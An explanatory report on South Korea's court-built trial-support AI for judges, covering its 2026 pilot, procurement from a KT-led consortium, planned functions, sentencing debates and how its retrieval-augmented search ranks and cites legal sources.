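# South Korea's Trial-Support AI for Judges

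## What did South Korea's courts open in February 2026?

South Korea's trial-support AI is a legal research system that runs inside the courts' internal network. Judges and court staff type in a legal question in ordinary language, and the system returns a short answer with the precedents and statutes it is based on. The Supreme Court announced the pilot launch on 13 February 2026. The project belongs to the National Court Administration (NCA), which manages the courts' budget, staff and computer systems under the Supreme Court. A group of contractors led by the telecoms company KT is building the platform over about four years, according to Financial News' *KT, Supreme Court 'AI Platform for Supporting Court Work' Construction* (2025).

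In February 2026, South Korea's courts opened the first, fairly modest phase of a longer plan. This phase gave judges a new way to look up the law.

### What a user can do with it

Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, reported the announcement the day it was made and described how a query runs. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a foreigner's alien registration counts as notice to a mortgage lender, as a Korean citizen's registration does. The judge can type in that question as it stands. The system picks out the legal issues, searches for related material and summarizes the main points. It shows the precedents or statutes behind the answer next to the summary, so the judge can read them directly.

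The material includes Supreme Court precedents, lower-court judgments, statutes, the Supreme Court's rules, official interpretations, practice manuals and annotated commentaries. The platform runs on the courts' own infrastructure, and judges' questions are not sent to a public service such as ChatGPT.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by repeatedly making that prediction. This procedure does not guarantee that the answer is true. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. In legal work, the typical example is a precedent that does not exist, and South Korean judges already encounter these in lawyers' filings.

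In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method for reducing the problem, the system first finds relevant documents and the language model then answers from them. The law firm Shin & Kim describes RAG's purpose in much the same way in *공무원이 직접 만든 'AI 법령 비서' 시범 개시* (2026), a note on a different tool, an AI legal assistant that the government opened to civil servants in July 2026. The courts' system, as Choi described it, works in a similar way, searching first and then producing a summary with its sources attached.

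Choi's report calls the documents "training data", which is probably loose wording. Training a model on a document changes the numbers inside the model, and the model cannot reliably identify that document as a source afterwards. In retrieval, the document stays in a searchable store, and the system can show it next to the answer. The pilot shows its sources, so it must use retrieval for at least some of the collection. The courts may also have trained a model on some of the same texts.

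Press accounts differ on whether the pilot includes generative AI, meaning AI that writes new text. Choi reported that it does. Four months later, Lee (2026), in *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms*, wrote that the judiciary had finished the first of four stages and was "also pushing to introduce generative AI into the system", which suggests the pilot had none. Choi's account seems more reliable because it comes straight from the announcement and describes written summaries, which a plain search engine does not produce. Lee may be referring to the larger functions still to come.

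### What the first phase leaves out

A judge can ask the system about a point of law, but it does not read the files of pending cases. According to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, the courts hoped to start developing a second phase in 2026 that would outline a dispute from the complaint, the written arguments and the defendant's response. Help with checking a judge's draft ruling for logical errors or awkward phrasing would come after that.

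The announcement uses "analysing key issues" to describe two different functions, one current and one planned. At present, the system looks for the legal issues in a question that the user has typed, so the user has already read the file and worked out what to ask. The planned function would start from the case itself.

The February opening corresponds to only the first function in the NCA's 2025 planning report, legal search and analysis. The Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'* lists others from the report, including review of case materials, a "law clerk" function that would put together review reports, speech-to-text for hearings, and forecasts of whether a civil or family dispute could settle.

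The functions that Choi reported for the pilot do not include drafting judgments or recommending outcomes. When the pilot opened, the Supreme Court warned that some answers may be inaccurate or need supplementing, that users must verify them, and that the final review and judgment remain with the user. The NCA took the same position on commercial chatbots in a separate guidebook for judges, which it planned to distribute from March 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released*, the guidebook includes a checklist for judges to confirm that they treated the AI's output only as reference material and made the final decision themselves.

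The warning gives much less protection against missed precedents than against false or misdescribed ones. Because sources appear next to each answer, a judge can quickly open a cited precedent and check whether it exists and supports the summary. But nothing on the screen shows that the search has missed a ruling. To find it, the judge has to search again by other means, which is the work that the system was supposed to save.

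### The courts and their administrators

South Korea has three levels of general courts. Most civil and criminal cases start in one of 18 district courts or their 42 branches. A single judge usually hears them, but a panel of three hears cases that the law treats as more significant. Appeals go to a high court or, in some cases, to an appellate panel within the district court. The Supreme Court hears final appeals. Specialised courts handle family, administrative, bankruptcy and intellectual property matters. The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) gives these figures in an overview of its organisation and puts the number of judges at 3,150.

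The same overview describes the NCA as an internal organisation of 956 people, 21 of them judges, under the direction of the Chief Justice. Its minister is a Supreme Court justice, who hears no cases while in the post. The NCA's legal duties include personnel, budgets, facilities, statistics and the study of judicial systems. It does not decide cases. Court administrators therefore commissioned the system for judges who do not answer to them in their rulings.

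Before ruling, a judge needs to know what the relevant statute provides, how the Supreme Court has interpreted it and how other courts have applied it to similar facts. Manuals and commentaries help with procedure and with questions that no court has settled. Law clerks, who are qualified lawyers on terms of up to three years, do some of this research for judges. In 2024 the Supreme Court also had 101 researchers of its own, 69 of them judges. The trial-support AI is meant to speed up part of this work.

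### How much a precedent counts

South Korea is a civil-law country, so its law comes mainly from statutes, and one court's ruling does not formally create a rule for every later case. Article 103 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, in the Asia Pacific Forum's copy, requires judges to rule independently, "according to their conscience and in conformity with the Constitution and laws", and does not mention precedent.

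The more exact rule is in Article 8 of the *Court Organization Act*, under which a higher court's decision binds the court below it "with respect to the case in question" (English translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI). If the Supreme Court overturns a judgment and sends the case back, the lower court must accept the Supreme Court's decision in that case, but a different judge who hears a similar case later has no such duty.

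In practice lower courts usually follow the Supreme Court anyway. The direct evidence for this is thin. *How Courts Generally Work in South Korea* (2016), a post on a Korean law blog, states it without figures. But the structure of appeals gives a good reason to believe it. If a district judge departs from the Supreme Court's reading of a statute, the losing party can appeal, and the final appeal goes to the Supreme Court, which will probably apply its own reading and reverse. At that point Article 8 does bind the lower court. The parties then get the result that the precedent indicated at the start, but months or years later.

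The Supreme Court could change its mind, but the Act makes that harder than an ordinary decision. A small panel of justices can decide a case if all its members agree, unless the court needs to modify an interpretation it adopted earlier. Such a case must go before a bench of at least two-thirds of all the justices.

The question about alien registration comes from a real dispute described in the blog post. The trial court accepted the registration as sufficient. The appellate court disagreed, reasoning that alien registration gave mortgage lenders weaker notice than a citizen's registration and that lenders might need protection. The Supreme Court sided with the trial court. A judge who faces the same question today is free in principle to prefer the appellate court's reasoning, but would be unwise to do so without knowing that the Supreme Court rejected it.

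A research tool therefore has to find the Supreme Court's latest ruling on the point, since the full bench may have replaced an older interpretation. Lower-court judgments are useful mostly as examples of how judges have applied a rule to particular facts. An answer based only on the appellate judgment would be misleading, even though the judgment is genuine.

### What judges searched with before

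Judges already had a large legal database, the Comprehensive Legal Information System, which is also open to the public. According to the Supreme Court of Korea's *Public Services*, its case law consists of roughly 60,000 decisions by lower courts, 80,000 by the Supreme Court and 5,000 by the Constitutional Court. Users can look up statutes, court rules and legal literature there too. Hyperlinks connect precedents, legislation and literature, and a legal thesaurus and autocomplete help users who do not know the right term.

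To research the alien registration question with a keyword search, a judge has to guess which words earlier courts used (perhaps "constructive notice" or "mortgagee"), try several combinations and then check the results for relevant rulings. The search can miss rulings that dealt with the same problem in other words, although the thesaurus should catch some of these. According to Choi, the new system works from the intent and context of the question. If that works as intended, it should find the differently worded rulings. It also gives the judge a summary to start from.

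The AI's written summaries can also misstate the law, even when every document they draw on is genuine. The old database could return an incomplete list or irrelevant cases, but it didn't summarize the law, so the instruction to check answers matters more now.

The collection also seems to be larger. The Korea Times reported that the pilot draws on every ruling since 2013, which would be far more than the 60,000 lower-court decisions in the older database. The courts already kept judgments from all cases nationwide in an internal archive, so the texts were not new to them.

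The name can cause some confusion because South Korean judges have had a "trial support system", JUSTICE, since 2007. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Digitalization Progress* explains that JUSTICE helps judges manage hearing schedules, follow the progress of cases and draft judgments electronically. A separate system handles filings and records of pending cases. The Supreme Court of Korea's *Case Management System* lists its functions as filing, assignment to a judge, delivery of documents and preservation of records. The AI's first phase works with published law, past judgments and reference books, while its second phase would have to work with records of pending cases.

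### Who had access

Choi said the intended users were judges and court staff. Neither Choi nor The Korea Times reported how many people received access in February, or whether the NCA limited the pilot to certain courts. The Supreme Court planned to collect users' comments during the pilot and use them to improve the accuracy of the system's answers and how it presents its evidence.

Use appears to be optional. The best evidence is a civil judge's comment to Edaily in November 2026, reported in *"엉뚱한 판례만 주르륵"…판사가 외면하는 '재판지원 AI'* (2026). The judge, who sits at the Seoul Central District Court, said that it was mainly some associate judges, the junior members of three-judge panels, who were trying to use the system, and then only for reference. A judge would be unlikely to describe a compulsory tool that way. But this is one judge's account of one court, and some other court may expect its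 staff to use the system.

The public cannot use the trial-support AI. In June 2026 the Supreme Court announced plans for a separate AI search that would let people look for lower-court judgments without knowing legal vocabulary (홍, 2026, *대법, 'AI 지능형 판결문 검색 시스템' 개발 추진…국민 사법 접근성 강화*). Until that exists, litigants without lawyers have the keyword database and the courts' online judgment search.

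## Why did the courts build their own system, and what is planned next?

The courts' stated reason for the project is trial delay. When KT announced its contract in July 2025, Financial News reported that the Supreme Court expected the platform to resolve delays and raise productivity. The courts chose to build their own system because officials did not want internal court data to reach outside AI companies.

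### How slow trials are

The Civil Procedure Act gives a first-instance court five months to decide a civil lawsuit, but courts often miss that limit. *3 Out of 10 Civil Cases Exceed Sentencing Period* (Baek, 2020) reports a National Assembly member's analysis of court data. Of the roughly 5.3 million first-instance civil lawsuits courts handled between 2016 and June 2020, 65.1% finished in time.

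The total caseload is a less useful figure because it includes many cases that can't be full lawsuits. Courts received 6,915,400 cases in 2024, up 3.7% from 2023, according to the Judicial Yearbook figures in Asia Business Daily's *Era of 7 Million Lawsuits*. That is about 2,200 for each of the country's 3,150 judges. About 4.7 million of the cases were civil, but Baek's figures work out to roughly 1.2 million civil lawsuits a year.

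Case files have also grown, according to a 2021 Judicial Policy Research Institute study cited in Asia Business Daily's *Judges' Top 'High-Difficulty Cases'*. In corporate and tax cases at the Seoul Central District Court, the average file grew from 76.3 pages in 2014 to 508.9 in 2019, and the average processing time rose from 219.4 days to 332.4. The newspaper calls the rise in processing time a 16.3% increase, but its own figures give about 52%. Longer files may not have caused the longer processing times, since harder cases would produce both. But if judges spend most of their time reading, the planned summaries of case files matter more than the legal search that opened in February 2026.

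Some courts got faster before the AI arrived. The average time for a criminal appeal at the high courts fell from 167.6 days in 2024 to 148.4 days as of October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criminal Appeals to Supreme Court Surpass 3,000 Cases Per Month*. A Seoul High Court official pointed to an extra criminal division there and a new one at the Incheon branch, while a Supreme Court official warned that the improvement might be temporary. The Seoul High Court also cut its civil processing time by more than two months in a year. A comment in Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Civil Case Processing Time Shortened by Over 2 Months* attributed this to "focused" trials. The judiciary is also due to gain 370 judges over five years. If trials get shorter in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

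### From a study group to a contract

Judges were working on the idea before the NCA had a plan. In 2023 a group made up mainly of judges founded a 33-member AI community inside the courts, Asia Business Daily's *Launch of 'Artificial Intelligence Community' for Research Supporting Court AI Trial Work* reported. Its president, Lee Suk-yeon, then a senior judge at the Patent Court, said that judges were getting older, case files were getting thicker, and support staffing had not improved compared with other countries. Many members thought AI could do basic tasks and leave the more advanced work to judges. Some had already programmed their own tools. A small group at the Patent Court was working with KAIST, a science and technology university, to test whether a small language model could summarise written submissions.

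The NCA held its first AI lecture for judges and staff in May 2024. Lee Nam-seok, the NCA official who gave it, said the courts' AI must not leak internal data to companies such as OpenAI or Microsoft, and that the NCA would prefer to run it on the courts' own servers. Asia Business Daily's *The First Step in Creating an AI Ecosystem within the Court* reported the lecture along with a survey of the judges' AI group. Of 29 respondents, 19 wanted AI to provide similar judgments, 17 wanted better search and 16 wanted summaries of written arguments. Fewer wanted draft judgments (12 for civil and family cases, 11 for criminal ones). The respondents were few and already interested in AI, so their answers are weak evidence about judges in general. Still, the platform's phases follow roughly the same order, with search first and help with rulings last.

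The NCA had a written plan for an AI platform for judges by October 2024. Yoo (2025), in *AI platform for judges planned in South Korea, marking endorsement for AI*, reported that the document was prepared for an internal meeting that month and became public only in April 2025. On 13 January 2025, the Judicial Policy Advisory Committee, which advises the Chief Justice, recommended that the judiciary develop its own AI models to protect trial data and personal information. According to MLex's *Let's build own AI models for courts, South Korea panel advises* (2025), the committee wanted gradual development, reliable data, enough staff and money, and an organisation to run the models. The project predates this advice, as the NCA had been planning a platform for at least three months by then.

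The NCA's planning report, the information strategy plan (ISP), came out in spring 2025. On 28 April the NCA set up a Judicial AI Committee to review the judiciary's AI projects and verify them during development. Lee Suk-yeon, now a Supreme Court justice, chairs it. She also holds a joint professorship in computing at KAIST, according to Asia Business Daily. She is well qualified, but she has promoted court AI since 2023, so the committee is not a fully independent check on the project.

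The courts signed the contract with the KT consortium in July 2025.

### What "in-house" means

The courts own the platform and run it on their own servers, but private companies build it. KT designs the whole platform and supplies a language model adapted to law. LBox contributes its experience running a commercial legal AI service, and Konan Technology provides tools for searching and labelling data. The fourth company in the group is MT Data.

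Choi reported that the system does not rely on commercial large language models, which is true only in the narrow sense that the courts have avoided an outside service that receives judges' questions. Financial News' *AI Goes to the Supreme Court and Schools* (2026) lists KT's own Mi:dm 2.0 and two models called Llama K, which KT presumably built on Meta's downloadable Llama models. When KT won the contract, it said it planned to use Mi:dm to expand its business with government and corporate customers.

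Even 50 years of Singapore's case law seemed too little to train a robust model from scratch, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts*, a summary of a webinar with court representatives from three countries. A court that wants a capable system therefore has to start with a model someone else has trained, and adapt it or connect it to the court's own documents.

The arrangement protects data better than it protects the courts from dependence on suppliers. If KT's model falls behind or a search component fails, the NCA will probably need the same firms to fix it, since they know how the parts fit together. The advisory committee's condition about staff and organisation matters here because the NCA would need enough engineers of its own to maintain the system, replace a model or change contractors.

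### The cost and the end date

The Asia Business Daily reported a planned budget of 16 billion won, with development to finish by 2028. The contract is for 14.49955 billion won over four years, according to *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원* (최, 2026). That is about $10 million, and about 9% less than planned. The most likely explanation is that the plan was an estimate made before any company had bid, though the higher figure may also include items outside the contract. The courts sign a separate agreement for each year's work and signed the second in April 2026, but spending has since lagged behind the budget.

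The end date is less certain. MLex's *South Korea judiciary to build AI platform to help judges* (2025) described a four-year plan starting in 2025. Counting 2025 as the first year makes 2028 the last, which agrees with The Asia Business Daily. But KT says the project will take 45 months, and 45 months from July 2025 ends in April 2029. If the project had begun in April 2025, when the plan became public, it would have ended in December 2028. The schedule may have moved back three months because the contract came later than planned. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but either way spring 2029 is the better estimate if the project keeps to its contract.

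### What the planned functions would do

KT divides the project into four phases, with 128 requirements in 12 areas. The table below combines The Asia Business Daily's description of the functions in the ISP with the development order The Korea Times reported.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal search | A question in ordinary language | A summary with precedents and statutes | First, in pilot since February 2026 |
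| Review of new cases | A new complaint or indictment | The claims or charges, the penal provisions that apply, and a checklist for that kind of case | Probably second |
| Summary of case files | Complaints, written arguments and responses | The main points of the dispute | Second |
| Issue analysis | The same documents | The points on which the parties disagree, with a visual comparison | Second |
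| "Law clerk" reports | Case materials and related legal sources | A review report on the legal issues | No phase announced |
| Checks on draft rulings | A judge's draft | Logical errors, formal mistakes and awkward phrasing | After the second |
| Speech to text | Audio of hearings and statements | Courtroom subtitles and transcripts | No phase announced |
| Settlement forecasts (optional) | Documents from civil and family cases, with similar precedents | The chance of settlement, possible terms and amounts | No phase announced |

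Summarising a case file and analysing its issues are different tasks, even though both belong to the second phase. Suppose a woman sues her brother for 50 million won that she says she lent him, and he answers that the money was a gift. A summary needs only to restate the two accounts correctly. Issue analysis must identify that both sides agree on the payment but disagree about its purpose, so the judge needs evidence of what they intended. If the system instead presented the amount as the main issue, it would direct the judge to the wrong question even if every sentence in its output were accurate.

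The review of new criminal cases involves a similar step. The ISP calls for the system to show the penal provision in force at the time of the alleged act. To do this, the software has to find the date of the act in the indictment, identify the offence and select the version of the statute that applied on that date. The current version would be wrong if the legislature had since raised the penalty.

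The public descriptions of the later phases don't make clear how much of a ruling the AI would write. The Korea Times described a tool that checks a draft for errors, which implies that the judge has already written it. But KT's list of services includes help with drafting judgments and review reports. The difference matters because a judge who starts from a machine's draft may not have worked through the reasoning the way a judge who wrote the draft has.

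KT also mixed existing and planned features in its March 2026 announcement. It said the legal search service supports real-time speech-to-text and the review of new cases. The pilot does not read case files, so KT was probably describing the whole platform.

The courts have more reason to leave out the settlement forecasts than any other function, and the ISP marks them as optional. The system would show the forecasts before the first hearing and could also suggest an amount based on judgments in similar cases. If the parties then failed to settle, the judge who had seen the forecast might have to decide the case with the system's figure already in mind.

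### The 2025 roadmap and the sentencing project

In December 2025 the Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap, which sets out the judiciary's AI plans in stages and goes well beyond legal research. According to *Governing adjudication with AI* (Oh, 2026), its tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism, the chance that an offender will commit another crime. Such an assessment predicts what a particular person will do and could affect how long that person spends in prison. A bad legal search result can also do harm, but a judge can check it against the statute or precedent, which isn't possible for a recidivism forecast at the time of sentencing.

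The sentencing-support AI is separate from the trial-support AI and belongs to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines judges use to choose punishments. The project's 2026 budget was 6.58 billion won, compared with 4.24 billion for the trial-support AI, but by October the commission had not chosen a contractor, 최 reported.

The project is meant to help judges decide on a sentence. A former chief judge said in the 2024 report on the NCA's lecture that judges in criminal cases look for similar cases and check what sentences other courts gave. A search tool could meet that need by listing comparable judgments. The objections to a system that predicts or recommends a sentence are much stronger. If past courts treated some group of defendants too harshly, a model that learned from their sentences would tend to repeat the pattern.

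The courts have received differing advice on using AI in sentencing. In August 2025, the Judicial AI Committee supported the gradual use of AI in criminal trials and sentencing, provided that someone verifies its fairness and reliability and judges keep the final review, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). A Seoul National University team that the NCA commissioned to study how foreign courts use AI was more hesitant. It said a "sentencing evaluation system" raises problems of legitimacy and fairness and needs more thorough study before the courts decide on it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chatbots, Verdict Prediction, Compensation Claims... Foreign Courts Expanding AI Usage*.

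The necessary research does not exist yet, according to Oh and the co-author. They reviewed Korean studies on predicting court judgments and found none written jointly by an engineer and a legal scholar. None of the legal studies had evaluated a Korean model. Oh and the co-author argue that designers should build in legal requirements from the start, including the judge's duty to give reasons and the rule that punishment must match the defendant's own culpability. Before any court deploys a complex system, they want to see controlled access to data, as well as simpler models that show which facts pushed a prediction up or down.

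They also want developers to separate three predictions: whether the defendant is guilty, which provision applies and what the sentence should be. A model that learns only from the sentences of convicted people cannot predict guilt, so its output makes sense only after the court has convicted.

### Buying a system instead

The Los Angeles Superior Court took a different route and began testing a commercial product, Learned Hand, in February 2026, the same month the South Korean pilot opened. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported that about six civil judges had access and that the trial would run into early 2027. The software summarises hundreds of pages of filings, drafts tentative rulings, and can imitate a judge's style using samples of their earlier writing. The court's presiding judge, Sergio C. Tapia II, said in Learned Hand's announcement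 that "as always, judges make the final decisions."

Los Angeles judges could use AI on case files from the first month, while South Korean judges were still waiting for that function in late 2026. The NCA opened its legal search about seven months after signing with KT, which is quick for a new system on a closed network, but planning had begun well before the signing.

The cost comparison depends on scale. The Los Angeles contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to LAist, or about $52,000 for each of the six judges. The KT contract comes to a little over $3,000 for each South Korean judge, spread over nearly four years. Building has less of a cost advantage than these figures suggest, because the price per judge of a bought product would almost certainly fall if thousands of judges used it, and the Los Angeles contract also includes a plan for tests in criminal, family and probate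 cases. A court can also try a product cheaply before committing to it. Riverside County, also in California, has a $10,000 agreement to test Learned Hand, and staff attorneys there use it mainly to draft research memos.

Confidentiality is the best argument for the courts building their own system. Complaints and written arguments contain medical histories, business secrets and family disputes. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A contract can restrict what those companies keep, but the text of a filing presumably still has to pass through their models. The NCA ruled out leaks to such companies in 2024.

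This argument is weaker for the first phase, in which judges type in questions of law. A question can reveal something about a case, but a judge can usually leave out names and other details. The judiciary already buys AI for some legal research. According to LexisNexis' *대한민국 법원도서관, 법률 생성형 솔루션 Lexis+ AI 실무에 활용하여 국제 역량 강화*, the Supreme Court Library has used the company's Lexis+ AI since January 2025 to find foreign legal information. The courts could have bought a Korean legal search product for the first phase and built a system only for the case files.

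They might also have had a better tool. Learned Hand can adopt new models from three leading companies as they appear, while a 45-month contract can leave a court with models that have fallen behind since the project began. In November 2026 Edaily quoted a complaint that the trial-support AI resembles a web portal's search engine and looks especially weak beside generative AI.

Building their own system gives the courts more control. They can decide which documents it searches, test a new version before judges see it, and keep the old version running if the new one is worse. A court that buys a service may have to accept the supplier's changes and its word on quality. Learned Hand, for example, tests its product for accuracy and bias, but LAist reported that it had not published any results.

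### Sharing one with the government

Three South Korean ministries built an AI statute assistant in about a month, using mostly existing parts, and opened it to all civil servants on 14 July 2026. Shin & Kim explain that the government's common AI platform already had a retrieval system for statutes, so civil servants could put the assistant together without specialist developers. The assistant draws its answers from about 60,000 Supreme Court precedents, 240,000 items of statutes and administrative rules, and 50,000 local regulations from five regions. Its answers are material for review and have no final legal force.

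The month understates the real effort because it excludes the time spent on the platform and the data. Newspim's *율촌, 법제처 생성형 AI 법령검색 시스템 전방위 자문* (2026) reported that the legislation ministry also has a separate project to build a generative AI search system for statutes, with the law firm Yulchon as an adviser, so the quick version evidently did not cover everything the ministry wanted.

The assistant's collection has a large gap for judges because its precedents come only from the Supreme Court. The trial-support AI also searches lower-court judgments, which the courts could in principle add to a shared platform.

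Independence is a harder problem because the assistant runs on the government's internal network. This keeps data away from foreign companies but leaves it with the executive branch, whose agencies are often parties in court. If a judge hearing a tax dispute asks the assistant whether the authorities can reassess a taxpayer after a certain deadline, the question shows which argument the judge is taking seriously. A record of it would sit on a system run by the same branch of government as the tax authorities. Technical limits on access could reduce the risk, but the losing party would have to trust that those limits worked.

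Statutes and published precedents carry no such risk. The courts could copy the government's prepared collection onto their own servers, which would avoid some duplicate work and keep judges' questions inside the court network. This was probably not realistic when the NCA chose its contractors, because the statute assistant opened a year after the KT contract.

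## How does the system turn a judge's question into an answer with sources?

In March 2026, KT said its legal search service for the courts combines a vector database with RAG, Financial News reported. A vector database stores passages of text with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so software can match a question to a passage even when the two share few words. KT did not describe the steps between the judge's question and the sourced summary that Choi reported. Most RAG systems handle these steps in similar ways, so usual practice is a reasonable guide, though the courts' version may differ.

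### Preparing the documents

Before a judge types a question, software splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. It does this because a long judgment deals with many points, and the search needs to find the one relevant to the question.

Statutes are easy to split into passages. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of test questions on Korean law, notes that Korean statutes are regularly divided into articles and paragraphs, and that neighbouring provisions usually deal with the same subject. Each article can therefore serve as a passage.

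Judgments are harder to split into passages. The Supreme Court often restates the lower court's reasoning before rejecting it, so a passage that ends after the restatement can reverse the meaning of the ruling. In the alien registration dispute, such a passage would look like a ruling in favour of the mortgage lender. If the search found it without the next passage, the model could present the losing argument as the law. Developers usually reduce this risk by letting neighbouring passages overlap and labelling each with the court, date and case number.

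A separate program, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. No single number has a meaning that a person could name, but the model's developers train it to give similar vectors to texts on the same subject. The database stores each vector with its passage and a reference to the original document.

Specialist vocabulary can cause errors at this stage. In everyday Korean *seonui* means goodwill, but in civil law it means being unaware of some fact. An embedding model trained mostly on everyday text could match the word to the wrong passages. A manager at Korea Western Power, a state-owned electricity company, described a similar problem with its internal chatbot, saying the AI had misread terms that only power plants use and had summarised results wrongly, according to ZDNet Korea's *검색만 하던 AI는 끝…공공 현장 파고든 에이전트* (2026).

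The same embedding model also turns the judge's question into a vector. Many systems first have a language model rewrite the question as one or more search queries, and the issue analysis that Choi described may be such a step. For example, if a judge asks whether a foreign tenant who registered his address before the bank took its mortgage can stay in the flat, the rewritten query would include alien registration and notice to lenders.

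### Ranking passages by similarity

The software now has to decide which passages are closest to the question. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

For the top part, the software multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the results. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that a vector does not score higher just for being longer. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

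In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the judge asks whether alien registration counts as notice to a mortgage lender, and the question vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so the denominator of the formula is also 1.

| Passage | Invented content | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A judgment on alien registration and mortgage lenders | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
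| B | A commentary on how tenants give notice to lenders | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 | 0.64 |
| C | A provision of an immigration statute on the legal effect of alien registration | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |

If the software passes on only the two highest-ranked passages, the language model never receives C. C may well be the statute that controls the case, but it ranks last because it deals with immigration procedure and does not mention tenants or mortgages. The judge would get a fluent answer with two genuine and relevant sources but without the provision that decides the question.

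In this example the software could pass on all three passages. But a real collection has millions, and C might rank 200th. Passing on hundreds of passages takes more computing, and a language model can overlook the important one, so developers have to set a limit. KT has not said what limit it set for the courts.

### Finding what a single search misses

Legal questions often need more than one provision. Of the 226 questions in *KoBLEX*, 171 need two or three. In one of them, B forges an official certificate, and A buys it and uses it to look for a job. Article 225 of the Criminal Act covers B's forgery and sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Article 229 covers A's use of the certificate, but it sets the penalty only by reference to the forgery provisions. If a search found only Article 229, the judge could not tell from the result how long A's sentence might be.

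Lee and colleagues also propose a search method for such questions, called PARSER. A language model first drafts its own version of the provisions that might apply. These drafts may be wrong, so the system uses them only as search queries, not as sources. A draft written in the style of a statute tends to resemble real statutes more closely than the judge's question does. To continue the invented example, suppose the model drafts a provision on the effect of alien registration, with the vector (0, 0.8, 0.6). The similarities are now 0.64 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.96 for C, which moves C, the immigration provision, from last place to first.

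PARSER then ranks the results a second time. In the first search, the embedding model processes the question and the passages separately, which is fast because the passage vectors already exist. A reranker processes the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. This is more accurate but too slow for a whole collection, so PARSER reranks only the passages that the first search returned. A language model then picks the most relevant provision. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, PARSER found the right provisions much more often than a single search did. One of PARSER's two lead developers also worked at KT, but that is not evidence that the courts use it.

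The NCA is working on a different remedy. At a September 2026 conference hosted by Konan Technology, one of the contractors, an NCA official described a project to map the relations between statutes, precedents and cases. ZDNet Korea calls this map an ontology. For instance, it could record that judgment A interprets provision C. If a search found A, the software could then follow the link to fetch C, regardless of C's similarity score. A link could also show that the Supreme Court had reversed a judgment.

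The conference report also describes controls on the search. The system would assess how well the results fit the question, reword the query or search again if necessary, and stop without answering if it lacked sufficient grounds. ZDNet Korea presents these as controls the system needs, so some may not be in the pilot yet. Even if the last control worked, it would not help with the missing provision in the example, because A and B look like a good basis for an answer and the system would not detect the gap.

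### Writing the answer and attaching the sources

The software next gives the language model the question, the chosen passages and instructions, such as to answer only from the passages, as a single input. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The passages make an accurate answer much more likely, but the model can still merge two rulings, drop an exception or add something it learned in training.

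The simplest way to attach sources is to list every passage that the search passed on. The judge can then see which passages the model received, but not which of them, if any, supports a given sentence. Other systems have the model put a source label after each statement, and software turns the label into a link. This makes checking quicker, although the model can attach the wrong label. Choi reported only that the precedents or statutes appear alongside the answer, which fits either method.

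A program can catch misquoted statutes without judging meaning, by searching the source for the exact words and rejecting the quotation if they are missing. *LEGALMIDM* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this check on training data for a Korean legal model. It would work equally well on finished answers, but it only shows that the quoted words exist, so a model could still quote Article 229 correctly and apply it to the wrong person.

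### The models KT has named

KT has not said which of its three named models, Mi:dm 2.0 or the two called Llama K, writes the answers in legal search. (English-language reports also spell the first one "MI:DEUM" or "Trust:um", since the Korean name is a play on the word for trust.)

Mi:dm 2.0 is the better documented model. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (KT Tech. Innovation Group, 2026) describes a Base version with 11.5 billion parameters and a Mini version with 2.3 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For the Base version, KT trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, then added layers so that the larger model could build on what the smaller one had learned. KT also designed its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that Korean text takes up fewer tokens.

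People wrote about 86% of the training text, and most of that came from the web. The rest was synthetic text that software had translated, rewritten or generated. Academic papers, books, government documents and dictionaries made up 0.71% of the training text. The open datasets that KT used also contain administrative documents, so this figure does not include all the official text. Mi:dm 2.0's general training still probably included little legal text, so a court would have reason to want further training on it.

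The model can take in about 32,000 tokens at once, which is enough for the first phase, where it needs to read a question and a few dozen short passages. The limit is tight for the second phase, which will summarise case files. At a rough guess of 600 tokens per page, the model could read about 53 pages at once, while the average corporate or tax file at the Seoul Central District Court had 509 pages in 2019. Software would have to summarise such a file in parts and then combine the summaries, which could leave out a detail that looks minor in one part but matters because of something in another.

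KT has newer models that would ease this problem. In July, *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun, 2026) reported on a successor with 32 billion parameters. By October the company was preparing Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, which has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time. It can take in 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as Mi:dm 2.0, according to *KT, 1200억 파라미터 '믿음 K 3.0 프로' 이달 출시* (안, 2026). KT has not said whether the courts will get either model.

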